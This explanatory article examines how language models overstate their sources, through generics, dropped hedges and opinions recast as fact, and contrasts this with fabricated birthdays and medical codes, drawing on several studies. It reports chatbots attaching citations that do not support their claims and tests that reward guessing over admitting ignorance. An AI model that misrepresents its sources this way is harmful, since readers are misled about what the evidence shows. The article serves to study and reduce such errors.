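# Interpretive overconfidence in language model outputs: generalising from limited sources and treating rare facts as typical

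## What it means for a model to claim more than its source

Interpretive overconfidence is an error in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, goes beyond what real source material supports. The model may present a senator's opinion as fact, or a result from one hospital as a result about patients everywhere. This differs from fabrication because the output contains no invented name, date or quotation. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, used the term for mistakes they found when testing chatbots on the kind of documents a reporter works with. The term describes wording and implies nothing about whether a program can feel confident.

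Training adjusts a language model's internal settings until it is good at predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a very large body of text. To write, the model calculates which words are likely to follow the text so far, adds one, and repeats. As Cossio (2025) points out in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, this procedure does not directly target accuracy; the text is accurate to the extent that accurate continuations are also probable. A model that writes this way can still plan ahead. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that Claude chooses possible rhymes in a poem before it writes the line that leads to them.

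A language model draws on patterns from training, which researchers loosely call its memory, and on the text it is given, which includes the user's question and any accompanying documents. Some tasks should rely mainly on the documents. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines summarising as producing a shorter version of a document that preserves its information. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step first finds passages relevant to a question, and the model then writes an answer from them, often with citations. In both tasks, the source is the text that the model receives or retrieves and should report on.

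A model may still answer from memory when it is given a source. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, took a value, such as a date, that appeared both in a model's answer and in the retrieved passages. They changed it throughout the passages and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original value, it had used its memory rather than the passages. Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test this way came from memory. The rate depended on the size of the change. For one model, it was 4.6% when the date moved by two to five years and 16.3% when it moved by more than a century. In the four larger models, at least 89% of the answers from memory still carried a citation, so a citation is weak evidence that a sentence came from the cited text.

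### Supported and true

A statement in a summary or a sourced answer can be checked against its source and against what is true in the world. Maynez and colleagues separated these two checks for summaries, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) adopted the distinction, using "faithfulness" for agreement with the source and "factuality" for agreement with world knowledge. A statement can be factual without being faithful. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) give the example of a summary that includes the words "water is odorless" when the source passage says that water has a smell.

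Suppose a clinic's leaflet reads: "We examined 60 smokers and 60 non-smokers. Chronic bronchitis was present in 21 of the smokers and 6 of the non-smokers. Antibiotics cure colds." A model summarising it could produce any of the following sentences.

| | True in the world | False in the world |
|---|---|---|
| **The leaflet supports it** | "More of the smokers than of the non-smokers examined had chronic bronchitis." | "Antibiotics cure colds." |
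| **The leaflet does not support it** | "Smoking causes chronic bronchitis." | "Most smokers have chronic bronchitis." |

The sentence about what smoking causes is the easiest to accept without checking. It is true, and much larger studies established it long ago, but a count of 120 people at one clinic could not have established it. Someone who takes it for the clinic's finding will overestimate the clinic's evidence, even though their belief about smoking is correct. This matters once they have to decide how far to trust the leaflet on a point where no larger studies exist.

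The sentence "Antibiotics cure colds" is supported by the leaflet but false. Changing it to "The leaflet claims that antibiotics cure colds" makes it true as well as supported, because it is now a statement about the leaflet.

Support and truth tend to go together, but only loosely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2023 study of question-answering systems in which the correlation between an answer being correct and being supported was only 0.45, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

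Researchers disagree about how to judge true statements that the source doesn't support. Maynez and colleagues accept them where they improve a summary, much as a good sports report adds background missing from the match record. Bao and colleagues label them "benign" when a reader would find them acceptable. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, are stricter. When a user asks only for a summary of a text, they count any broadening of its conclusions as a fault, even if the broader conclusion is true. This strict view seems right when a reader wants to know what a particular document establishes, but it is needlessly severe when the reader wants to learn about smoking, say, and doesn't care what a particular leaflet says about it.

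Definitions of "hallucination" differ on whether a model's claims should be checked against a source or against the facts. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of tests for language models, reserves the word for conflicts with the user's input or the training data and classes errors about the world under factuality. In the broader sense, a hallucination is any statement in a model's output that its source, or the facts, do not support. A test that only compares summaries with documents would pass "Antibiotics cure colds" if the document said so, while a test against medical knowledge would fail it. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) want every test to declare what it treats as the truth and which source takes priority in a conflict. In their example, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that Holmes is fictional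 and has no real address. Whether this is a hallucination depends on whether the test gives priority to the passage or to the real world.

A source can support a claim without stating it. Maynez and colleagues do not count paraphrases, or anything a reader could infer from the document, as hallucinations. A model may fairly conclude from the leaflet's figures that most of the smokers examined did not have chronic bronchitis.

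### One sentence, rewritten

A model overgeneralises when it makes a statement about a wider group, time or range of circumstances than its source covers. This usually happens through small edits that each look like ordinary tidying. Another invented source, a medical article, contains this sentence: "In a trial of 412 adults at two Dutch hospitals, 9% of those given the drug reported headaches." Each row below starts from the sentence in the row above.

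| Move | Result | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the number | "In a trial of 412 adults at two Dutch hospitals, people given the drug reported headaches." | The proportion; 9% and 90% now read alike |
| Drop the group studied | "People given the drug reported headaches." | Who took part, how many, and where |
| Past tense to present | "People given the drug report headaches." | The sign that this happened on one occasion |
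| Minority to "often" | "Patients given the drug often report headaches." | The fact that about nine in ten reported none |
| Finding to advice | "Patients prone to headaches should avoid the drug." | The line between what happened and what to do |

The first two moves only delete information, and what remains is still accurate, since people given the drug did report headaches. But without the deleted figures, such as "9%", readers can't see that "often" is wrong.

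The original sentence was modest. Its 9% refers to the people given the drug, not to all 412 adults. If half of the adults received it, about 19 people reported headaches. The sentence gives no figure for people who took a placebo, so it cannot show that the drug caused any headaches. Advice about taking the drug would also require knowing how bad the headaches were, how much good the drug did and what the alternatives are.

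"People given the drug report headaches" is a generic statement, meaning a general claim with no word for how many people it covers. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) note in *Generics in science communication* that such a sentence, for example "statins reduce cardiovascular events", can mean some, many or all. They asked 432 people, along with ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, to rate how widely 18 research conclusions applied when worded in different ways. The past-tense versions scored about a third of a point lower than the generic ones on a five-point scale. Laypeople read the generic versions more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers did, and both chatbots rated them as broader still. A scientist can therefore write a generic and mean it narrowly, while a lay reader takes it broadly, without either making an obvious mistake.

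A change of tense is probably the weakest of the ways a model can claim more than its source. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, showed three annotators pairs of sentences, one of them edited, and asked whether the second claimed more than the evidence supported. A majority saw the intended increase in 31 of 32 pairs where the edit strengthened a quantifier (from "some" to "most", for example), but in only 26 of 45 where it turned a single observation into a standing property, typically by changing the tense. For the other 19, the annotators mostly thought the edit had not changed the strength of the claim. A study that counts every shift into the present tense as an overgeneralisation will therefore include some that readers would not consider overgeneralisations.

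Chen and colleagues also distinguish two ways of overclaiming that the headache table combines. Scope is the set of situations a claim covers, and it grows when a writer widens the population, moves to a new domain, or strengthens a quantifier. Strength is how firmly the writer commits to the claim, and it rises when the writer deletes a condition, adds an intensifier such as "substantially", or removes a hedge.

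A hedge is a word or phrase that marks uncertainty, such as "may" or "suggests". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) traces the idea to the linguists George Lakoff and Bruce Fraser, who saw hedges as a way for speakers to show how committed they are to what they say. Suppose the invented article continues, "The headaches may depend on the dose." If a summary changes this to "The headaches depend on the dose," it presents a conjecture as a result. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), which used a language model to rate journal articles, found that hedges were close to universal in most fields, so a summariser has many chances to drop one.

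The last way to overclaim is attribution drift, which is losing track of who said something, so that an opinion reads as a fact. Suppose the article quotes an outside pharmacologist, also invented, who says, "I think this drug is too risky for people who drive at night." A summary might read, "The drug is too risky for people who drive at night." This omits both the hedge "I think" and the speaker, so a reader can no longer ask whether the pharmacologist had seen the trial data, worked for a competitor or was speaking off the cuff.

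### When a wider claim is legitimate

Researchers run a drug trial on 412 Dutch adults to find out what will happen to other patients, and that requires generalising. Peters and Chin-Yee write that broad statements are an essential part of science when the evidence warrants them, and that members of the public reasonably want to know what a result means for them now. Such statements become a problem when, for example, the sample is unrepresentative or researchers have failed to rule out other explanations. A comparison group, participants who resemble the wider population and similar results from other trials could together justify the sentence "The drug causes headaches in some adults." If a model has such evidence from elsewhere, its answer can include that evidence while distinguishing what this trial found from what other studies show.

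An unsupported generalisation does harm because the reader cannot detect it from the summary alone. Someone who reads only "Patients given the drug often report headaches" cannot tell that the figure was 9%. Checking this takes more work than checking a date, because the reader has to find the passage in the source and compare how much each sentence claims. Hagar and colleagues judge interpretive errors harder to spot than wrong names or dates because they sound plausible and fit what people expect to read.

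A research paper written by an AI system can report its numbers accurately and still overstate its findings. For *ScientistCrew*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) had two people check five such papers. They found that one of the 618 numbers was wrong and that five sentences claimed more than the study had tested. One of these sentences said that mislabelled training data lowers the accuracy of "linear classifiers", a whole family of methods, but the experiment had tested only one of them, logistic regression. ScientistCrew's automated checker had passed a sentence with the same flaw. It had matched the sentence to a well-supported claim about logistic regression and then accepted the wider wording.

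A short phrase such as "This study suggests" can show readers that a claim rests on particular evidence. When Peters and colleagues asked which wording would best report a statistically significant finding of medium size, 64% of the human participants chose "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose the generic, "XYZ is an effective treatment". Many called the generic overconfident. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, often on the grounds that it was direct and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek-V3.1's choices mostly matched the humans', so not all models prefer the generic.

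## Invented codes and birthdays: what fabrication is and how it differs

The overclaims described so far all start from something real, such as a trial result or a pharmacologist's opinion. A fabrication is a hallucination that invents a particular person, code, date, number, quotation or reference. Researchers understand fabrication better than interpretive overconfidence, partly because fabrications are easier to count. Another reason is that researchers have a mathematical account of one cause of fabrication, though it explains little about interpretive overconfidence.

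### Three wrong birthdays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's lead author. They told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title and university, and none gave the right title or year.

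"Why Language Models Hallucinate" calls a birthday an arbitrary fact because no pattern connects it to anything else. A model can learn spelling from examples and then spell words it has rarely met, but seeing a million birthdays doesn't help it work out another person's. If the training text never mentioned someone's birthday, the model has no basis for telling the true date from the other 364.

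Kalai and colleagues then show that a model that cannot recognise true statements will also generate false ones. Their imagined test, Is-It-Valid, is half true statements and half random falsehoods. A date passes if the model's own probability for it is above 1/364. If the model has never read about a person and has no reason to prefer any date, it gives each one a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the true date fails along with the false ones. They prove that a model generates errors at a rate at least roughly twice its error rate on this test. Suppose a fifth of the true statements concern people missing from the training text. The model wrongly rejects all of these, which make up 10% of the whole test, so its error rate when it answers birthday questions itself is at least roughly 20%.

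The facts that appear exactly once in a training set provide an estimate of the facts it lacks, which nobody can count directly. The method goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a training set has ten sentences about birthdays: five about Einstein's, three about Marie Curie's, and one each about two private citizens'. If we remove one sentence at random, the chance that none of the other nine mentions the same person is two in ten. The next birthday sentence from the same kind of text has about the same chance of being about somebody new. The two private citizens' birthdays are used only to estimate what is missing, and the model may remember them perfectly well.

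For questions of this kind, with N training examples, the paper's bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \;\geq\; sr - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here err is the model's error rate, and sr is the singleton rate, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N. |E_c| is the number of possible wrong answers to a question c, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model produces the answers it rates above a threshold and how often those answers occur in real text.

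If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in training, a model with no further training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms lower this minimum a little. With 100 million training examples and no miscalibration, they subtract 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, leaving a minimum error rate of 18%. With only a million examples, the minimum drops below 8%, so the bound is most informative for very large training sets.

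A model could avoid these errors by repeating only the birthdays it had read and otherwise answering "I don't know". Its output would then no longer match the distribution of the text it learned from, so δ would be large and the lower bound on its error rate would disappear. Ordinary training tends to push δ towards zero, because correcting this mismatch reduces prediction error. The bound therefore applies to base models, which have learned only to predict text. Kalai and colleagues reject the view that hallucination is inevitable, since a database of questions and answers that replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate.

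Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on very simple models that predict each item from the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records and varied the share of records that appeared exactly once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The bound allows the hallucination rate to be lower than the share because miscalibration rose too. In separate experiments, they deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which cut hallucination by up to 40% without reducing accuracy.

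### Tests that reward guessing

After this first stage, post-training turns the base model into a usable chatbot and could teach it to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, even a one-in-365 guess is worth making. Of ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. This shows that the tests reward guessing, but it does not measure how much of any model's guessing results from that incentive.

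OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares two models on a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model ranks first on accuracy. If each correct answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, the newer model ranks first, with −4 points per hundred questions compared with −51.

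Kalai and colleagues want ordinary tests to state such penalties in the question. For example, a question might include an instruction to answer only if more than 90% confident, because a mistake loses nine points and "I don't know" loses none. Some evaluators already penalise errors. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, reports that Anthropic used a score of plus one, minus one and zero in 2026. Artificial Analysis' public rankings, *All evaluations*, include a knowledge test that deducts points for wrong answers. Claude Fable 5.2 has the top score on that test, 67, with an accuracy of 79%.

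The lecture also covered the simple remedy of asking the model twice and abstaining if the answers differ. This lowered both the error rate and the accuracy of four leading models on the same set of factual questions. It would have caught the invented birthdays, because blind guesses vary. It seems less likely to catch a model that turns 9% into "often", because the model could make the same change both times.

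### Medical codes that do not exist

SNOMED CT is a catalogue that gives each clinical concept a numeric code, such as 233604007 for pneumonia. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could attach these codes to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. They held out 68 of their 272 summaries for testing. The task had four versions. In one they supplied the phrases, and in two the model had to find them. In the fourth, a search step offered five real candidates for each phrase and the model chose one. They counted a code as a hallucination if it did not exist in the current US edition of SNOMED CT.

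Without the search step, 11% to 19% of the codes the models produced did not exist. When each distinct code is counted once, the share was 19% to 55%. The ranges differ because real codes recur more than invented ones. Suppose a model outputs 100 codes, of which 85 are real but include only 20 distinct codes, while the other 15 are all different inventions. Invented codes make up 15% of the output but 15 of the 35 distinct codes, or 43%. In the study, a few invented codes came up often, while many others appeared only once or a few times each. Many real codes were similarly rare, so rarity alone does not show that a code is invented.

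With the search step, GPT-5.2 invented no codes and each Claude model invented one, but many of the real codes were still wrong. Only 16% to 20% of the models' annotations in this version matched the reference annotations. Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing system, and they used its software to help create the reference annotations. This makes the accuracy figures a less neutral measure than the hallucination rates, because whether a code exists does not depend on anyone's annotations.

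### Does the birthday argument explain the codes?

The argument partly fits this task, because nothing about pneumonia suggests the code 233604007, and a model that has not learned it can only guess. One prompt also required a code for every phrase, with no option to decline. Another instructed the model to write zeros when it was unsure, but 12% to 19% of the codes produced with that prompt still did not exist.

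Findings on the role of frequency are harder to reconcile. If guessing at unseen facts were the main cause, models should invent codes mostly for rare concepts. Born and colleagues estimated how common each concept was by running their company's software over 100,000 discharge summaries. The correlation between a concept's frequency and its hallucination rate was −0.04, so frequency accounts for less than 0.2% of the variation in that rate. By contrast, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a strong inverse relationship between how often a fact occurs in training and how often models hallucinate about it.

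Part of the explanation may be that the two works concern different frequencies. A concept can be common in hospital notes while its code is rare in training text, because doctors write "WBC" for a white blood cell count and leave the code to software. Many of the phrases that produced the most invented codes were everyday blood-test abbreviations. The correlation also measures only how well a straight line fits, so a few extremely common concepts could hide a sharp difference between codes that a model has seen once and codes it has seen ten times.

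Another possibility is that models have stored many of the codes but cannot retrieve them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this idea with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95% to 98% of the facts when the prompt reproduced the passage leading up to them. Without step-by-step reasoning, though, leading models could not recall 25% to 33% of the facts when the questions were worded differently. Rare facts were nearly as likely as popular ones to be stored but were much harder to recall. A three-letter abbreviation in a laboratory table is a poor cue for a nine-digit code, so models in the medical study may also have failed to recall codes they had stored, although Born and colleagues did not test for this.

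Unlike birthdays, SNOMED CT codes also contain a check digit. This last digit is calculated from the others and exposes most typing errors, so getting it wrong is closer to an arithmetic mistake than to forgetting a birthday. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that the original version of the bound treats every unseen statement as equally likely to be true. That assumption fails in fields such as materials science, where known chemistry makes some untested formulas more plausible than others. It also fails for codes, because the check digit rules out most strings of numbers. Born and colleagues' tables imply that at least 96% of the distinct invented codes broke the formatting rules, nearly always at the check digit, although their conclusion puts the share at about a third.

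Kalai and Vempala (2023) introduced the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, but they saw no statistical reason for a model to invent references to publications, since most publications appear in training text many times. They suggested that limited model capacity might be to blame. The same probably holds for common medical codes. The code study is therefore compatible with the bound, which sets a minimum rate of fabrication for base models and does not rule out other causes. But the study does suggest that in chatbots the other causes matter a great deal, and that familiarity with a topic does not prevent a model from inventing details.

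### Five differences

| | Fabrication | Interpretive overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| **What the model invents** | A particular thing, such as a date or a code | No particular thing; the claim is wider or firmer than the material |
| **Whether the source is in front of the model** | Often not | Usually |
| **Whether a lookup can settle it** | Often, if a good record exists | Rarely; someone has to compare the claim with the passage |
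| **All-or-nothing, or a matter of degree** | Mostly all-or-nothing | A matter of degree |
| **What a citation check catches** | References that do not exist | Nothing, unless the checker also reads the source |

In the code study, the models had the hospital notes but not the catalogue, and giving them a small part of the catalogue almost ended the inventions. That remedy helps little when a model turns "9% reported headaches" into "patients often report headaches", because the model already had the 9%. The once-seen bound does not cover this error either. Kalai and Vempala found no clear statistical argument that models must make mistakes about a text they have been given, since a checker could compare each output with the text and discard the failures. This works only if the checker can recognise an overclaim, and the one that Nguyen and Bagci tested missed a widened claim.

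These errors also don't fit easily into the standard division of hallucinations. Cossio separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the text the model was given, from extrinsic ones, which conflict with the training data or reality. If an article says that the US drug regulator approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary that says the regulator rejected it contains an intrinsic hallucination. A summary that says Ebola is now preventable doesn't contradict the article and may even be partly true, but it goes well beyond the approval of one vaccine.

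A lookup is most useful when the invented item should appear in a complete list. Software can reject a non-existent medical code in a fraction of a second, but whether a real code is the right one is harder to check. When Born and colleagues supplied the phrases, between 41% and 56% of the models' codes were real but did not match the reference. Birthdays have the same problem, because 3 July is a real date and only its link to Kalai is invented. Checking that link requires a record of Kalai's birthday, which would settle the question.

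There is no comparable record for checking whether "often" fairly describes 9%. "Sometimes" would be milder and "usually" would be worse, so graded scoring, which some tests of AI research reports use, suits such errors better than counting answers as right or wrong. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not distinguish errors by size. When the source contains an answer, the model should give it with its limits intact rather than say "I don't know". A fabricated birthday is usually too specific, as when a model says "30 September" but could only justify "sometime in autumn", whereas overgeneralisation makes a specific finding too broad.

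Checking only that each citation leads to a real document will catch an invented paper but miss a real paper that supports less than the sentence citing it. Searching the document for the names and numbers in the sentence is more thorough, but a claim broader than its source can still contain all the right ones. Most of the errors Hagar and colleagues found in their newsroom test were not inventions, so checks limited to invented details would have missed them.

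### Borderline cases

Suppose a summary rewords the hypothetical pharmacologist's remark about driving at night but still puts it in quotation marks: "Night drivers face an unacceptable risk from this drug, in my view." This is a fabrication because those words don't appear in the article, even though the opinion is hers. Without the quotation marks, the sentence would be a fair paraphrase. If the invented quotation were "Nobody who drives should ever take this drug," the summary would also overclaim, because it would stretch her opinion from night driving to all driving. Turning that quotation into a paraphrase would remove the fabrication but not the overclaim.

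A fabricated number can also come from reading too much into real ones. A model that writes "19 patients reported headaches" in a summary of the invented drug trial is assuming that half of the participants received the drug, which isn't stated in the article. The figure is a fabrication, even though the model may have calculated it from numbers in the article. If the article had given the size of each group, the same calculation would have been a legitimate inference.

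The code study also has borderline cases. Between 3% and 5% of the distinct codes that the models produced without the search step were real but retired. Others came from editions of SNOMED CT specific to particular organisations, such as Britain's National Health Service. GPT-5.2 sometimes used a different catalogue, LOINC, and gave the correct LOINC code for one blood measurement. Born and colleagues treat all of these as kinds of hallucination, and they are errors, since the task asked for current US codes. But they are not fabrications, because the codes exist. Giving a retired code resembles overgeneralising across time, since it treats a code that used to be valid as if it still were.

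## A newsroom test: opinions turned into statements of fact

Reporters covering a long court case may have hundreds of documents to read, and some now ask a chatbot about them. Hagar and colleagues tested three tools on this kind of work in July and August 2025. They collected 300 documents about the US attempt to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Of these, 150 were news articles, 145 were legal documents and five were academic papers.

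ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-5, and Google's NotebookLM searched the documents for relevant passages before answering, and NotebookLM added citations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro processed all the documents at once, about 923,000 tokens (words or parts of words) for the full collection. The researchers asked each tool five questions about random samples of 10 and 100 documents, and then about all 300. ChatGPT accepted at most 100 files, so it gave 10 answers and the others gave 15 each.

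In the broadest question, the researchers asked the tools for the main arguments for banning TikTok. In the narrowest, they asked for those arguments as they appear in the Supreme Court's January 2025 ruling, with testimony, data and page numbers. They also asked the tools to compare that ruling with a *Washington Post* article about the case, and included both documents in every sample.

One of the researchers then read all 40 answers sentence by sentence and classified the hallucinations by type and severity, using a scheme that Rawte and colleagues published in 2023. A mild error adds a questionable but superficial detail, a moderate one is clearly false but plausible, and an alarming one is a fundamental distortion or a complete fabrication. Because there was only one annotator, we can't know how often a second reader would have agreed, and readers are more likely to disagree about an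 interpretation than about a date.

### Counting the errors

Twelve of the 40 answers (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM. Hagar and colleagues list 10 answers for Gemini and 15 for ChatGPT, but their design implies the reverse. The percentages are the same either way, because 4 of 10 and 6 of 15 are both 40%. The number of errors for each tool does change, because it has to be calculated from the paper's average per faulty answer. The table uses the counts from the design.

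| Tool | Answers | Faulty answers | Errors per faulty answer | Total errors | Errors per answer overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10 | 4 | 1.5 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Gemini | 15 | 6 | 4 | 24 | 1.6 |
| NotebookLM | 15 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0.4 |
| All three | 40 | 12 | 3 | 36 | 0.9 |

A total of 36 errors fits the other figures in the paper. Hagar and colleagues rate five errors, or 14%, as alarming and half, which would be 18, as moderate. With the swapped counts, the total would be 31, so five errors would be 16% and half would not be a whole number.

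Moderate and alarming errors make up 23 of the 36, or 64%. This is a share of errors, though the paper presents it as the share of faulty responses that introduce inaccuracies or tangents. It cannot be a share of 12 answers, since seven would be 58% and eight 67%. The 23 more serious errors could be spread across all the faulty answers or concentrated in a few.

ChatGPT and Gemini gave faulty answers equally often, but Gemini made two thirds of all the errors. ChatGPT's number of errors per answer was much closer to NotebookLM's than to Gemini's. The paper's description of how these tools go wrong is therefore based largely on six answers from Gemini.

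It also depends heavily on one question. ChatGPT and Gemini made errors every time they compared the ruling with the newspaper article, however many other documents they had. Those five answers are half of the two tools' ten faulty ones. On the other four questions, 5 of their 20 answers had errors. Hagar and colleagues advise newsrooms that the choice of tool matters more than the wording of the prompt, but in their counts, error rates differ more between that question and the other four (100% against 25%) than between tools (40% against 13%).

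### What the tools added and what they left out

Hagar and colleagues describe two main forms of interpretive overconfidence. In one, the tools made confident claims about a document's purpose or audience that had no basis in its text, such as describing an article as "written for a general audience" or a filing as "intended for legal practitioners".

Such remarks can be true, but the model has inferred them from the kind of document and presented them as if the document stated them. A newspaper's guide to a court case probably is for general readers, and many people would find that description harmless. A wrong inference, though, can mislead a reporter about how far to trust a source. A legal filing usually argues for one side, and a reporter who takes it for a neutral guide for lawyers may repeat its claims too readily.

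The comparison question may have encouraged these descriptions. Hagar and colleagues asked the tools to explain "the similarities or differences of the case", but both documents were about the same case, so the type of document and its readers were obvious things to contrast. This is only a guess, because the paper doesn't report which questions produced the descriptions.

The other form is attribution drift. A senator's opinion from a hearing became an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers, and concerns that a news article had quoted from a source became the model's own assertions. Sometimes a tool kept a vague marker such as "is seen as", which shows that the statement is somebody's view without identifying the person, so a reporter can't judge whether they are worth quoting.

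Whether a sentence presents an opinion as fact can depend on the surrounding text. Three of the five questions were about arguments. Suppose an answer has the heading "Arguments for a ban" and under it the line "TikTok gives the Chinese government access to Americans' data." The heading attributes the claim to supporters of a ban, though it doesn't name any. If a reporter copies the line into a story without the heading, it becomes a statement of fact. Annotators might count the original line as an error if they judge each sentence separately, but not if they judge the whole answer.

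Errors of interpretation can be serious. In one answer that the annotator rated alarming, ChatGPT presented the possible ban as American lawmakers' response in kind to Chinese policy, a claim that did not appear in the document it cited. The lawmakers and the proposed ban were real, but ChatGPT had added a motive that would change the story.

### Why almost everything was "miscellaneous"

Almost all the errors ended up in the scheme's "miscellaneous" category, because its other categories cover details that a model can get wrong, such as a number, a date or the meaning of an acronym. A sentence that repeats a senator's view as fact may get every such detail right and still claim more than the document does.

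Hagar and colleagues reread the errors that didn't fit existing categories, looked for patterns, and proposed two new categories, one for unsupported descriptions of sources and one for lost attribution. They don't report how many errors belong in each, so the study shows that attribution drift happens but not how common it is.

Several of the hallucinations were fabricated quotations, which conflicts with the paper's conclusion that "Models don't invent facts". The evidence supports the abstract's weaker claim that most errors did not involve invented entities or numbers.

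### Whether citations help

Hagar and colleagues attribute NotebookLM's lower error rate to its citations. This is plausible, because a tool that has to cite a passage for each claim is less likely to make unsupported ones. But the three tools differ in several ways, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the document handling. Searching the documents first does not seem to be enough to reduce errors, since ChatGPT did so and had the same rate of faulty answers as Gemini. The gap, 2 faulty answers out of 15 compared with 10 out of 25, could also be due to chance. A better test would give one model the same documents and questions with citations switched on and off.

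Even a correct citation may not prevent attribution drift. If a model writes "TikTok endangers national security" and links to the transcript of a hearing, readers can find the source but can't tell from the sentence that a senator made the claim. Citations might therefore do more to prevent baseless descriptions of documents, since those have no supporting passage to cite, than to prevent attribution drift.

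A much larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), offers some evidence on this because it scores sourcing and the handling of opinion separately. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published it. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity, an AI search tool. Journalists rated the 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

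They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included links to pages that did not support the claim and answers with no links. Accuracy problems came next, at 20%, often because the information was out of date. For example, three assistants named Francis as the current pope more than a month after his death. The assistants left out important context in 14% of the answers and seriously confused opinion with fact in 6%. The study's raw counts show a milder version of this confusion in another 17%.

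The table shows the share of each assistant's answers that had three kinds of significant issues. The figures for quotations cover only answers that contained quotations.

| Assistant | Sourcing | Opinion presented as fact | Inaccurate quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 15% | 6% | 4% |
| Perplexity | 15% | 6% | 11% |
| ChatGPT | 24% | 8% | 11% |
| Gemini | 72% | 6% | 20% |

Gemini and Perplexity had trouble with opinions at about the same rate, even though 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page and Perplexity often supplied long lists of links. This suggests that better sourcing does not prevent attribution drift.

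A comparison over time also suggests that an assistant can get better at handling opinions without getting better at citing sources. Among answers that the BBC evaluated, the share with problems separating opinion from fact fell from 12% in December 2024 to 3% in mid-2025. Copilot and Gemini improved most, although Gemini's rate of serious sourcing problems stayed at about 47%. The samples were small (362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second), and the product versions changed between rounds. The results don't rule out a benefit from NotebookLM's citations, which refer to documents that the user has chosen.

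Journalists at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, used the phrase "ceremonial citations" for references that make an answer look well researched but don't support its claims. Abbas and colleagues similarly found that models often attach citations to answers they produced from memory.

### How opinions change hands

The BBC and EBU study also contains clear examples of an assistant presenting a source's claims as fact. When Czech Radio asked what NATO does, Copilot stated as fact that membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". Its source was an interview with a politician, Alexandr Vondra. When Radio-Canada asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot gave the White House's explanation as fact, although several economists had refuted it.

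Other answers attributed opinions to the wrong source. Gemini told the Swedish broadcaster SVT that "critics, including SVT" thought Viktor Orbán's reforms had undermined Hungary's democratic institutions. SVT objected that, as a company, it had not criticised Orbán. Gemini also credited the Belgian broadcaster VRT with the view that the AI revolution would not have happened without the chipmaker Nvidia, when the speaker was Tom Simonts, a financial economist. Such errors can mislead readers and also harm broadcasters, by making outlets that try to be impartial appear to take sides.

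The study's design may have made such errors more common. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Gemini often responded with phrases such as "according to" the broadcaster, while linking to another outlet or giving no link. The BBC and EBU suggest that the request may have prompted these attributions, so people who ask the same questions without the request may see fewer opinions credited to broadcasters.

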